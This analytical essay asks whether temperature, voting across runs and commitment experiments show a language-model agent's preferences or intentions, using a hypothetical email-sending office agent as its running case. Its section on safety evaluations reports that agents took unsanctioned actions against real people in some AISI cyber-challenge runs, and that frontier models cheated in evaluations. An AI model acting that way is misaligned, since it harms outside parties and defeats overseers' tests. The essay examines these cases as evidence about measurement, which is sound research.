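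A temperature of 1 is special only because of how the network was trained. An engineer could double all of a network's scores and raise the temperature from 1 to 2 without changing its behaviour. If developers had divided the scores by 2 throughout training, a temperature of 2 would match the training text.

This argument supports T = 1 as the setting for predicting what a writer would do next. It doesn't show that the probability of sending an email at that setting measures how much the office agent wants to send it. Later training with rewards also moves the probabilities away from the frequencies in the text, so the reason for using T = 1 may no longer hold.

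*Reliability Under Randomness* cites earlier work showing that text can degenerate at T = 1 because the sampler occasionally picks one of the many very improbable tokens. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of being a bad choice, 63 percent of runs of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one bad choice. Operators therefore often discard improbable tokens before sampling. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95 percent. This can remove an unlikely action at any temperature.

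*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares language models' survey answers with people's, finds "no clear, natural value" for temperature. At low settings, the answers to several questions were concentrated on a few options. Higher settings reduced this problem but affected the rate of invalid answers, so the choice of temperature was a compromise.

The distribution at T = 1 may also understate what a network can do. Karan and Du approximated the whole-run rule by repeatedly rewriting parts of an output and accepting or rejecting the changes. On mathematics problems, models sampled this way without further training nearly matched versions trained with reinforcement learning, and they sometimes did better on other tasks. T = 1 is therefore a sensible reference point for comparing models, but a poor candidate for the setting that shows an agent's real preferences.

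### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

If temperature were part of the agent, one might expect the agent to have some access to it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. At 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high".

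The model has no direct access to its temperature setting, so it had to infer the temperature from what it had written. Comșa and Shanahan still count this as introspection in a lightweight sense, because the report is accurate and the temperature helped to cause it. They use the examples to clarify a concept and do not claim to measure how accurate such reports are.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can then say whether they have a fever, but not by introspection. They argue that a model's report counts as introspection only if the model has a more reliable way of finding out than an outsider could have using the same amount of computation or less.

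Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A second test used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did from the same sentences.

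Song and colleagues ran these tests in June 2025, and newer models may be better at guessing the temperature from their own text. But such a guess would still fail a condition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which excludes any report that a model could infer from its earlier outputs. Failure to report temperature is also weak evidence about whether a model can report its preferences, because temperature is a number in the sampling software, whereas a preference, if the model has one, would presumably be in the network.

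Temperature creates a problem for a mixed intention. Suppose the office agent plans to send with probability 0.7 and makes the choice with a single token. At T = 1, the network has to give "send" a probability of 0.7 before the software applies the temperature. At T = 0.5, it has to give "send" about 0.60, because the setting will sharpen that to 0.7. A network that cannot detect the setting cannot make this correction. Training could build in the correction if the operator never changed the temperature, or the agent could use a random-number tool instead.

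### Where the agent ends

On one view, the agent is the network alone, because training shaped its weights and an operator can change the temperature mid-conversation without altering them. An action probability of 0.7 is then due partly to the agent and partly to the temperature, which belongs to the agent's surroundings. But the network only scores tokens, not actions, and it cannot send an email until something else turns those scores into text.

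A second view counts the sampler as part of the agent. The network and sampler together form a stochastic policy, and 0.7 is a real property of that policy. One could compare the sampler to noise in a person's brain, which we normally count as part of the person. But then either every temperature creates a different agent, or one agent's preferences change in strength whenever someone adjusts the setting. Neither option is attractive if preferences are supposed to explain choices, because the change in temperature already explains the change in how often each action is chosen.

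Whether the sampler is part of the agent affects how we interpret experiments. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* elicited models' utilities at temperature 0 but sampled their work for each outcome at temperature 1. If the sampler is part of the agent, the study compared one agent's preferences with another agent's effort. Since rankings in forced choices hardly change with temperature, the difference in settings probably does not explain why preferences failed to predict effort.

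An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests a way to test which outputs a network treats as its own. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and in the next turn the model said the word was an accident. When they also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the network's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. An improbable token drawn by the sampler is a little like an inserted word, because nothing in the network strongly favoured it. One could therefore check whether a model disowns its unlikely draws more often than its likely ones. If it did, that would be some reason to place the sampler outside the agent.

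On a third view, the agent is the whole deployed system, including its instructions, tools and the software that carries out its commands. This is the natural choice for deciding who or what sent the email, and it makes the temperature one of the system's parts. It is a weaker basis for attributing preferences, because the operator could change many of those parts tomorrow. To find an attitude that belongs to the network in all its deployments, we should look for what stays the same when the temperature changes, such as the ranking of options in one-token choices and the ratios between their pairwise log odds.

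Users increasingly cannot make that comparison. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) surveyed 205 models and found 33 with no temperature control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. Some reject the setting, and others accept but ignore it. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Opus 4.7 ignores. With such a model, the engineer can still count 70 sends in 100 runs, but cannot convert the result to T = 1 without knowing what temperature the provider used.

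## What does agreement across samples show?

An engineer who can't see or change the temperature can still run the office agent many times and compare the results. Researchers use such comparisons to choose between a model's answers and to estimate how far to trust them. However, agreement between runs may not show that the model has made a decision.

### Voting over runs

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed a method called self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). A language model reasons through the same question several times, and the software returns the most common final answer, even if the runs reached it by different reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that voting over 40 runs raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

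A vote exaggerates whatever lead an answer already has. Suppose each run of the office agent independently favours sending with probability 0.7. The chance that at least three runs out of five favour it is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

With 21 runs, the majority favours sending 97 percent of the time. Even if an agent favours sending in only 55 percent of runs, the majority of 101 runs will favour it 84 percent of the time. These higher percentages come from the number of runs, since adding runs does not make the network more likely to favour sending in any one of them.

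Majority voting selects the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. An answer that is correct but appears in only 30 percent of samples can still win if the wrong answers are spread across several options. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, adding samples makes the vote less likely to be correct. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single run, a vote over 64 runs lowered expected accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 66 percent for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 percent for Qwen, because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions. Both models are small, and Llama did little better than guessing.

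Models that reason at length make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, so the network was the same in both conditions. When the smaller model got a mathematics problem wrong more than once, two of its wrong answers matched 51 percent of the time with reasoning and 38 percent without. The match rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. A vote of eight answers still removed about a quarter of the errors on the same problems, with or without reasoning.

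### Is the majority answer the model's view?

There is a reasonable case that the majority answer shows what the policy prefers. The policy gives each answer a total probability, summed over all the reasoning that leads to it. Which answer has the largest total is a fact about the policy, and a majority vote across samples is a better guide to it than a single run. We also ignore people's occasional slips when we say what they think. If the office agent's 30 waits are slips, the majority of its choices shows what it prefers.

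The majority answers to several questions can form a combination that no single run produced. Suppose the office agent sends the draft only if it judges that the user has approved it and that it is sound. In 40 of 100 runs, it judges that both are true. In 30, it judges that the user has approved the draft but that the draft has a mistake, and in the other 30, it judges that the draft is sound but that the user has not approved it. Each condition for sending then has a majority of 70 to 30, but waiting has a majority of 60 to 40, even though every run applied the rule correctly.

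If a deployed system samples several answers and acts on the majority answer, that answer is the system's decision. To count as the model's view as well, it should at least be consistent with the majority answers to related questions and stay the same when the question is reworded.

### Grouping answers by meaning

To measure agreement, one has to decide when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and option letters but harder for sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings rather than wordings. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, a classifier puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Feynman was born in Queens" implies that he was born in New York City, but the reverse does not hold, so those two answers belong in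 different groups. If a share p_k of the answers falls in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

If the model answers Queens in seven of ten runs and Brooklyn in three, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. If it answers Queens in all ten, the entropy is 0, even if every answer is worded differently. Without grouping answers by meaning, those ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30.

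Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from run to run. It cannot detect a wrong answer that the model always repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that a model made in its greedy answer and repeated in all fifteen sampled answers. They scored each detection method by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on repeated errors. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

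Other tests give similar results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models pick up these misconceptions from people and assert them confidently. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong.

### From facts to choices

When a question has one right answer, agreement across samples is stronger evidence of knowledge if there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and guesses uniformly at random on the rest. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, two guesses match one time in a thousand, so two matching answers almost certainly come from knowledge. With four options, guesses match a quarter of the time, and the chance that matching answers come from knowledge falls to 0.5/(0.5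 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80 percent. With two options, such as sending and waiting, it falls to 67 percent.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a difference in this direction. Fifty-three people in a graduate course each drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 models. In all six conditions, agreement predicted correctness better on a mathematics contest with a thousand possible answers than on science questions with four options, but the correlation never exceeded 0.59. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. In a later check on 48 of these questions, the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 36 percent.

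Choices often have no correct answer to check against. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that replace the majority answer after more reasoning or checking. It calls replacing a wrong answer with a right one a rescue, and the reverse a regression. If more reasoning changed the office agent's majority choice from sending to waiting, the engineer would have no answer key for telling whether the change was a rescue or a regression.

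Disagreement between runs also does not necessarily mean doubt. For example, the guard who watches the left door with probability 0.7 randomizes deliberately, which gives the choice an entropy of 0.61 nats.

Voting on actions has a practical limit too, because the software must hold back every run's email until it has counted the votes.

### Ten runs or a hundred

A small number of runs says little about the underlying rate. Statisticians often describe the uncertainty with a 95 percent Wilson interval. If the agent sends in k runs out of n, the interval contains every rate p that satisfies

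|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent sends in 7 of 10 runs, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for its probability of sending runs from about 40 to 89 percent. With 70 sends in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. Seven sends in ten runs does not establish that the agent sends more often than it waits, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in 17 percent of sets of ten tosses.

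A policy's actions may vary even when every sample agrees. Sending in ten out of ten runs is compatible with a sending rate as low as 72 percent, and the fifteen matching samples that Tan and colleagues required are compatible with a rate of about 80 percent. Some of the answers they classed as fully consistent would probably have varied if they had drawn a hundred samples.

### Changing the wording

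Running one prompt more times reduces uncertainty only about that prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore separates variation between repeated runs from variation between paraphrases of the prompt.

Suppose half the reasonable wordings of the office agent's instructions make it send in 90 percent of runs, and the other half in 50 percent. The average is 70 percent, but an engineer who tests only one wording will never see it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for correlated votes that shows how much this matters. If N runs each send with probability p, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed share is

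p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Two runs that share a randomly chosen wording are correlated because the agent sends more often under one kind of wording than the other. The correlation is the variance between wordings divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. For 100 runs of one wording, the formula gives a variance of 0.042, the same as for five runs with a fresh wording each time. The engineer therefore learns no more about the agent's average rate across wordings from the 100 restarts than from the five runs.

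Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. They repeated one prompt ten times to measure variation between runs, and used 30 prompts to measure variation between wordings. The 30 prompts had neutral, friendly or combative tones and described the respondent in slightly different ways. In 42 percent of the usable combinations of model and question, the two kinds of variation added up to more than the spread between different models' average answers.

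Nguyen and Ahmad used 30 wordings to ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. For 25 of the 29 alternative wordings, its answer differed from its answer to the reference wording. Its measured variation between runs was zero, but only because of how they queried it, so their figures can't show whether Claude's answers vary more between wordings or between runs. On at least half of the questions, the answers from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 3B barely varied between wordings or between runs.

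The effect of wording can be systematic. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models compare pairs of items, such as names or cities, and found that the choice of prompt could activate or suppress a preference. For example, a prompt that made models favour the first-listed name was likely to make them favour the first-listed city too. If the office agent's 70 percent were an average over prompts like these, it might reflect the mix of prompts more than any preference of the agent.

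The balance between the two kinds of variation also depends on what researchers measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 percent of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11 percent to repeated sampling. For fluency, the figures are 4 and 34 percent. However, its prompts differed in more than wording, since some assigned a persona and others restricted the format.

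For factual errors, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a semantic illusion if at least one equivalent wording gets the right answer, and a confabulation if every wording gets a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense. A similar distinction would help with the office agent. If it sends under every wording, there is some reason to look for a stable attitude, but if it sends under only one, the engineer should look at that wording first.

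### Agreement without commitment, and the reverse

Perfect agreement across samples can come from a fixed reflex. An office agent that always picked the first-listed action would pick "send" in all hundred runs if that were listed first, but it would have no plan to carry through if something got in the way.

Real models show milder versions of this. Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions and found that the majority answer kept the same content across orders for only 35 percent of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56 percent with GPT-4.1. Both models picked option D less often than chance, whatever answer it contained, so part of their agreement reflected an answer's position rather than its content. Trained refusals may be another example. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know"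 with the same low entropy as a confident correct answer.

Runs can disagree with one another even when the model is nearly certain of its answer in each. Bahuguna examined runs of Qwen2.5 7B that went against the most common answer to a question, and found that the model's median advantage for its chosen letter over the others was at least 20.4 in log odds, or more than 700 million to one. If the model had been hesitant in these runs, the advantage should have been small. Within a single question, the test did not detect greater certainty about the letter in correct runs than in incorrect ones. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already fixed the answer by the time the model wrote the letter.

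That inference is plausible, but the number is weaker evidence than it seems, because once a run contains "so the answer must be C", the model only has to copy that conclusion. Bahuguna calls such runs committed, meaning the answer was practically certain before the letter appeared. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) uses the word in another sense, for cases where a model gives the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 but still answers incorrectly. Neither definition requires the model to follow through on an action.

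The office agent could follow through on either choice, preparing for the client's reply in the 70 runs where it sends and continuing to wait in the other 30, even when the client complains. Only behavior after the choice can distinguish this agent from one that wavers in every run.

### Rates in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations often report how many runs contained some unwanted behaviour. After an incident in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

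Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2 percent. If all the runs had come from one policy, the Wilson interval would be 4.5 to 14.4 percent. But they came from several models, so 8.2 percent need not be the action probability of any of them. One model could account for all ten runs. AISI catalogued 19 actions in those ten runs, but actions in the same run should not be counted as independent samples, because an agent that has acted once may be more likely to act again.

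Separate rates for each model are closer to action probabilities, though they usually average over many tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates for five models in AISI's tests of cyber skills, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. A model with a rate of 14 percent might cheat in about one run in seven on every task, or in every run on about a seventh of the tasks.

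Based on such figures, AISI should expect unsanctioned action in roughly 80 runs if it ran the same challenge another thousand times with the same mix of models and the same set-up. This forecast is useful whatever the cause, because the people affected are no better off if the agent acted by mistake. An absence of incidents supports only a limited forecast, since a model that never misbehaves in 100 runs could still have a rate of almost 4 percent, or about 40 incidents in a thousand runs.

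The forecast does not depend on why the agents acted, so it cannot establish intent. Agents that misread the limits of their task could produce the same count as agents that understood the limits and planned to break them. A rate of 8 percent also does not amount to a weak intention, because the agent may have been fully committed in each of the ten runs and may never have considered the action in the other 112. AISI describes some of the activity as sustained, which is better evidence about those agents' aims than the rate is, because it is about what they did after they started.

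## Does a model commit itself once an action has been sampled?

The office agent's policy gives sending a probability of 0.7. Once a run has sampled the word "send", that word becomes part of the network's input and affects the probabilities of everything that follows. So perhaps the policy only leans towards sending, while a run can go on to intend it. The 0.7 would then be the chance that a run acquires the intention, and wouldn't measure how firmly the run holds it.

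*Intention Collapse* uses "intention" for the network's internal state before it writes, and treats writing as an irreversible reduction of that state to one sequence of tokens. If a run's intentions begin with a sampled action, however, writing helps to create them.

The draw affects what the model does later. Suppose many runs reach the same point with the same text, and the next token will be "send" or "wait". The network computes the same scores in every run and only the random number differs, so the draw is in effect a randomised experiment. If 95 percent of the runs that draw "send" later attach the file, but only 10 percent of those that draw "wait" do, the drawn word accounts for the difference of 85 percentage points.

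An effect like this isn't enough for an intention. A model that opens an email with "Cher" instead of "Dear" will probably continue in French, but that doesn't show that it plans to write in French and would stick to that plan if something got in the way.

### Tests for a run's intention

On Bratman's account, an agent with an intention carries the act through, plans the means, drops incompatible options and resists reopening the question. An engineer can test for these behaviors in a run only if some time passes between the decision and the act, because an agent can't reconsider an email it has already sent. Suppose a model writes at ten o'clock that it will send a draft at noon. The engineer can save the text then, sample many continuations from it, and intervene before noon.

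| Role of an intention | What the engineer does | A run that intends to send | A run that only leans towards sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the act through | Makes the mail server return a temporary error | Tries again | Decides afresh, and sometimes gives up |
| Planning the means | Moves the attachment to another folder | Finds it before noon | Often reaches noon without it |
| Dropping incompatible options | Has a colleague ask to leave the client until tomorrow | Says that the email is going today | Sometimes agrees, then sends at noon anyway |
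| Resisting reconsideration | Repeats the original instructions | Keeps to the plan | Chooses again, and waits in 30 percent of cases |

Repeated obstacles make the two kinds of run easier to tell apart. If the model decides again after every server error, with a 0.7 probability of sending each time, it will still be trying after three errors in only 0.7³, or 34 percent, of runs. If it keeps to its plan, it will still be trying in nearly all of them.

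The test of reconsideration needs a control, because a run that never reconsiders may just be unresponsive to new information. If the user writes at eleven that the price in the draft is wrong, a run that intends to send it should reconsider. The engineer is looking for a run that doesn't reconsider when the instructions are repeated but does when the user points out the error.

### When the preferred action stops changing

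*The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses a weaker test. It studies gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights, on a 9×9 text grid where the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model received the whole grid, reasoned at a temperature of 0.7, and moved left, right, up or down. For each of 1,276 such decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points, asked for an immediate answer each time, and recorded the probability of every move.

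Over these decisions, the average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 to 0.92. The most probable move switched 6.0 times on average before it settled, at a median of 49 percent of the way through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model stated its final choice. The most probable move had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

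The paper defines commitment as the point after which the most probable move never changes again. Every decision has such a point, because every sequence of preferences has a last change, and it can be found only in hindsight. The chance of a switch by the next cut fell from 13.3 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 percent in the last, which is better evidence that the model settles. But even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference switched again later in about 9 percent of cases.

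The model's writing also changed around this point. Sentences that reported information from the grid fell from 68 to 29 percent of the total, and sentences that worked on a solution rose from 25 to 45 percent. This resembles an agent that has chosen a goal and is now planning how to reach it. But words associated with checking also became 3.7 times as frequent, so the model may have been confirming its choice or reconsidering it.

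New information about the grid explains few of the switches. The researchers asked the model factual questions at each stage, such as whether a wall was to its left. In 682 changes of preferred move, the accuracy of its answers changed only 14 times. In three other cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and moved towards it anyway.

To test how much the reasoning text controls the choice, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision, A, with the opening part of the reasoning from another, B, in which the model had made a different move. Across 396 combinations, the model gave B's move an average probability of between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on how much of B's reasoning was included. It gave A's move less than 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its chosen move in only 5.8 percent of cases.

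So the text can carry a choice even into a situation the choice doesn't suit. But the text may also carry information. The effect appeared even when the researchers transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning, long before the preferred move usually settles. Early sentences mostly describe the grid, so the model may have accepted B's description of where it stood and then chosen a sensible move for that position.

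Another experiment comes closer to testing resistance to reconsideration. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning, claiming without explanation that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up move to be correct. In the 201 reported cases, the runner-up was not the move the model eventually made. The model switched to the runner-up every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

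An agent with a settled plan shouldn't abandon it because of an unsupported remark. But the remark appeared in the first person in the middle of the model's own reasoning, so the model may have treated it as a conclusion it had just reached. A fairer test of the office agent would put the same claim in a message from a colleague.

The experiment also cannot show whether a choice persists after the model acts on it. The model's input at each step included the current grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves or reasoning, so it could follow a plan over several steps only by working it out again at each one.

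The study's measure of the gap between belief and action assumes a version of the graded reading. To infer how much the model valued each position, the researchers assumed that it chose moves through a softmax over the values of the resulting positions. The fitted values predicted 45.2 percent of held-out moves after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers then counted a gap whenever another move had a higher expected value than the one the model chose, given its apparent beliefs. An agent that randomised on purpose would show such gaps while doing what it intended. The researchers say they use words like "belief" and "commitment" to describe measurements, not as evidence of human-like intentionality.

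### Sticking to a visible answer

If a sampled choice commits the model for the rest of a run, the model should keep that choice more often when it can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), using questions about the latitude of cities. Google's Gemma 3 12B first chose between two answers at a temperature of 1, then read advice and could change its answer. The researchers made up the advice but presented it as coming from another language model with a stated accuracy. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the others "xx" replaced it.

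The model changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the answer was visible to it and 32.5 percent of the time when the answer was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

Copying might explain this, so Kumaran and colleagues ran a control in which the model had to pick the even number out of two, a task it could do perfectly. They replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own original answer. The answer's correctness therefore had some effect on whether the model kept it, although the model still kept an obvious mistake in about a quarter of cases.

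Its responses to advice were less sensible. Suppose the model is 80 percent confident in answer b, and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy chooses a. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence in b should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as the theorem implies. In this example, that would lower its confidence to 0.37, so the model would switch to a when it should have stayed with b. Making the first answer visible reduced how often the model switched after opposing advice from 85 percent to 39 percent.

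These results show that a model can stick to a sampled answer, and that whether it does so depends to some extent on reasons. They are weaker evidence of intention, because the answers are claims about latitude rather than plans. Seeing its earlier answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. Intending to do something doesn't normally make a person more confident that it is the best option. A traveller who has settled on Italy can stop asking whether Austria would be better without becoming any surer that it wouldn't be.

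### Plans that begin before the words

During a run, a model may also have something like a plan before sampling the word that reveals it. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses an example from Anthropic's research on its model Claude. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued the poem with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active in the network before Claude wrote any of the second line. This representation made Claude more likely to end the line with "rabbit" and influenced the words leading up to it.

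Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in much smaller models, with as few as a billion parameters. When they changed a model's internal activity at the end of one line of verse, both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it changed. Planning a rhyme is a modest achievement, but it involves choosing means to an end.

Williams compares such representations with five marks of intention. Intentions direct behaviour instead of describing the world, settle what to do, and constrain further planning, and they can be abstract and concern the distant future. He also considers function vectors, which are patterns of activity that make a network perform a general task. For example, if researchers insert the vector for opposites while a model reads "common", the model answers "rare". In the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, Williams calls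 the overall result mixed, because these states are like intentions in many respects but differ in important ones.

Williams considers the case for planning fairly strong and the case for commitment the weakest. Before the second line of the poem begins, representations of "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are all active, and all influence what follows. Williams imagines running the model ten times and getting "rabbit" seven times. He thinks the representations bias the model towards an ending without committing it to one.

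This is a good objection to saying that the model intends to write "rabbit" at the end of the first line. It is less damaging to the idea that a run acquires the intention as it goes on. Suppose "rabbit" starts at 0.7 and "habit" at 0.3, and that the model would write "starving" with probability 0.2 if it were heading for "rabbit" and 0.01 if it were heading for "habit". Once the sampler has drawn "starving", the probability of "rabbit" is

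0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01) = 0.98

Sampling "starving" nearly settles the ending, several words after the planning began. Researchers could check whether the network's activity also settles by measuring whether its representation of "habit" fades after "starving" is sampled. If that representation stayed as active as before, the model would have lost the chance to use "habit" but would not have dropped it as an option.

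### Predicting a committed writer

The same calculation describes a reader guessing how someone else's poem will end, which suggests a rival explanation for everything a run does after a draw. The network has learned to predict text, and people who write that they will send an email at noon usually go on to find the attachment and turn down other plans. A model that predicts such a writer will do the same, so it could pass all four of the office agent's tests without having any plan of its own.

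The rival explanation fits the transplant results well, because a predictor would not be expected to treat reasoning from another decision differently from reasoning that belongs to the current one. It can also account for the persistence of visible answers, since people tend to stand by what they have said. But unless the explanation specifies in advance which writer the model is predicting, it is compatible with almost any result. When the model gave up a wrong answer about even numbers, for example, one could say that it was predicting a competent writer who corrects mistakes.

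To try to separate the two explanations, the engineer could replace the run's decision, "I will wait", with one it didn't make, "I will send it at noon", and check whether the run continues as though it had produced the new sentence. This test is limited because a network that reads the same text computes the same internal states, whoever wrote it. If the sampler could have drawn the inserted sentence at that point, the run will continue exactly as though it had. Only a sentence that doesn't fit the network's earlier activity could reveal a difference.

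Models seem to detect some differences of that kind. In the experiment with the inserted word "bread", Claude disowned the word unless the researchers had also added the matching pattern to its earlier activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they have read. Keeping track of this would be less useful to a system that only predicted text.

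Prediction and intention may also be compatible. Suppose the network infers that the writer plans to send at noon, and this inferred plan then leads the run to find the file, refuse the colleague's request and try again after an error. The plan began as a guess about a writer, but it now has the role of an intention in the run. Whether that makes it an intention depends on whether an intention is defined by its role or requires something more.

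### Keshet's argument from sampling

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet (2026) argues that choosing an action requires more than sampling it. His argument has four premises and concerns systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
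2. Bearing commitments takes intrinsic intentionality and an ability to attribute one's actions to oneself.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that ability, so they lack this free will.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. A state's intentionality is intrinsic if the state has meaning for the system itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C has derived intentionality, because it is about the temperature only for the people who use the thermometer.

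Keshet supports the premise about commitments by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The contrast is convincing, but some cases fall in between. We blame a driver who forgets to check a mirror, although forgetting doesn't express a commitment to anything. A defender of the premise could trace the blame to an earlier commitment to drive carefully, or to the lack of one.

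The second premise requires more than Bratman's roles do. Keshet holds that an agent must understand its action as its own and be able to answer for it. This may be right for responsibility, but it's too demanding for intention. A cat stalking a bird seems to intend to catch it, and a small child can intend to hide a toy, though neither can answer for its actions in Keshet's sense. His conclusion could therefore be true even if some runs have intentions.

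If responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality and transformers lack it, Keshet's conclusion follows without his premise about free will. He also says that freedom depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism, so he is not arguing that the systems would be free if they were less predictable.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Keshet supports it partly by arguing that developers train these systems to predict human-written text, and that sampling happens only when the finished model is used. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs. In the simplest version, the model samples an output, a scorer gives it a reward, and the training step raises the output's log probability in proportion to the reward.

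Which action is sampled during training can affect what the model is disposed to do later. Suppose the office agent decides with a single token, and its log odds of sending are 0.85. The slope of ln P(send) with respect to these log odds is 1 − P(send), or 0.3. If the sampler draws "send" and sending earns a reward of 1, a training step of size 1 raises the log odds to 1.15 and the probability of sending from 0.70 to 0.76. If the sampler draws "wait" and waiting earns nothing, the policy doesn't change.

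Williams draws on the same difference between kinds of training. On some theories, a state has the function of directing behaviour only if a process selected it for doing so, as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. Training a model to predict the next word of existing text may not select for such states, because the model doesn't produce any text, but training it on text it generates can. Some language models may therefore have states with this function, while others have states that merely happen to direct what they write.

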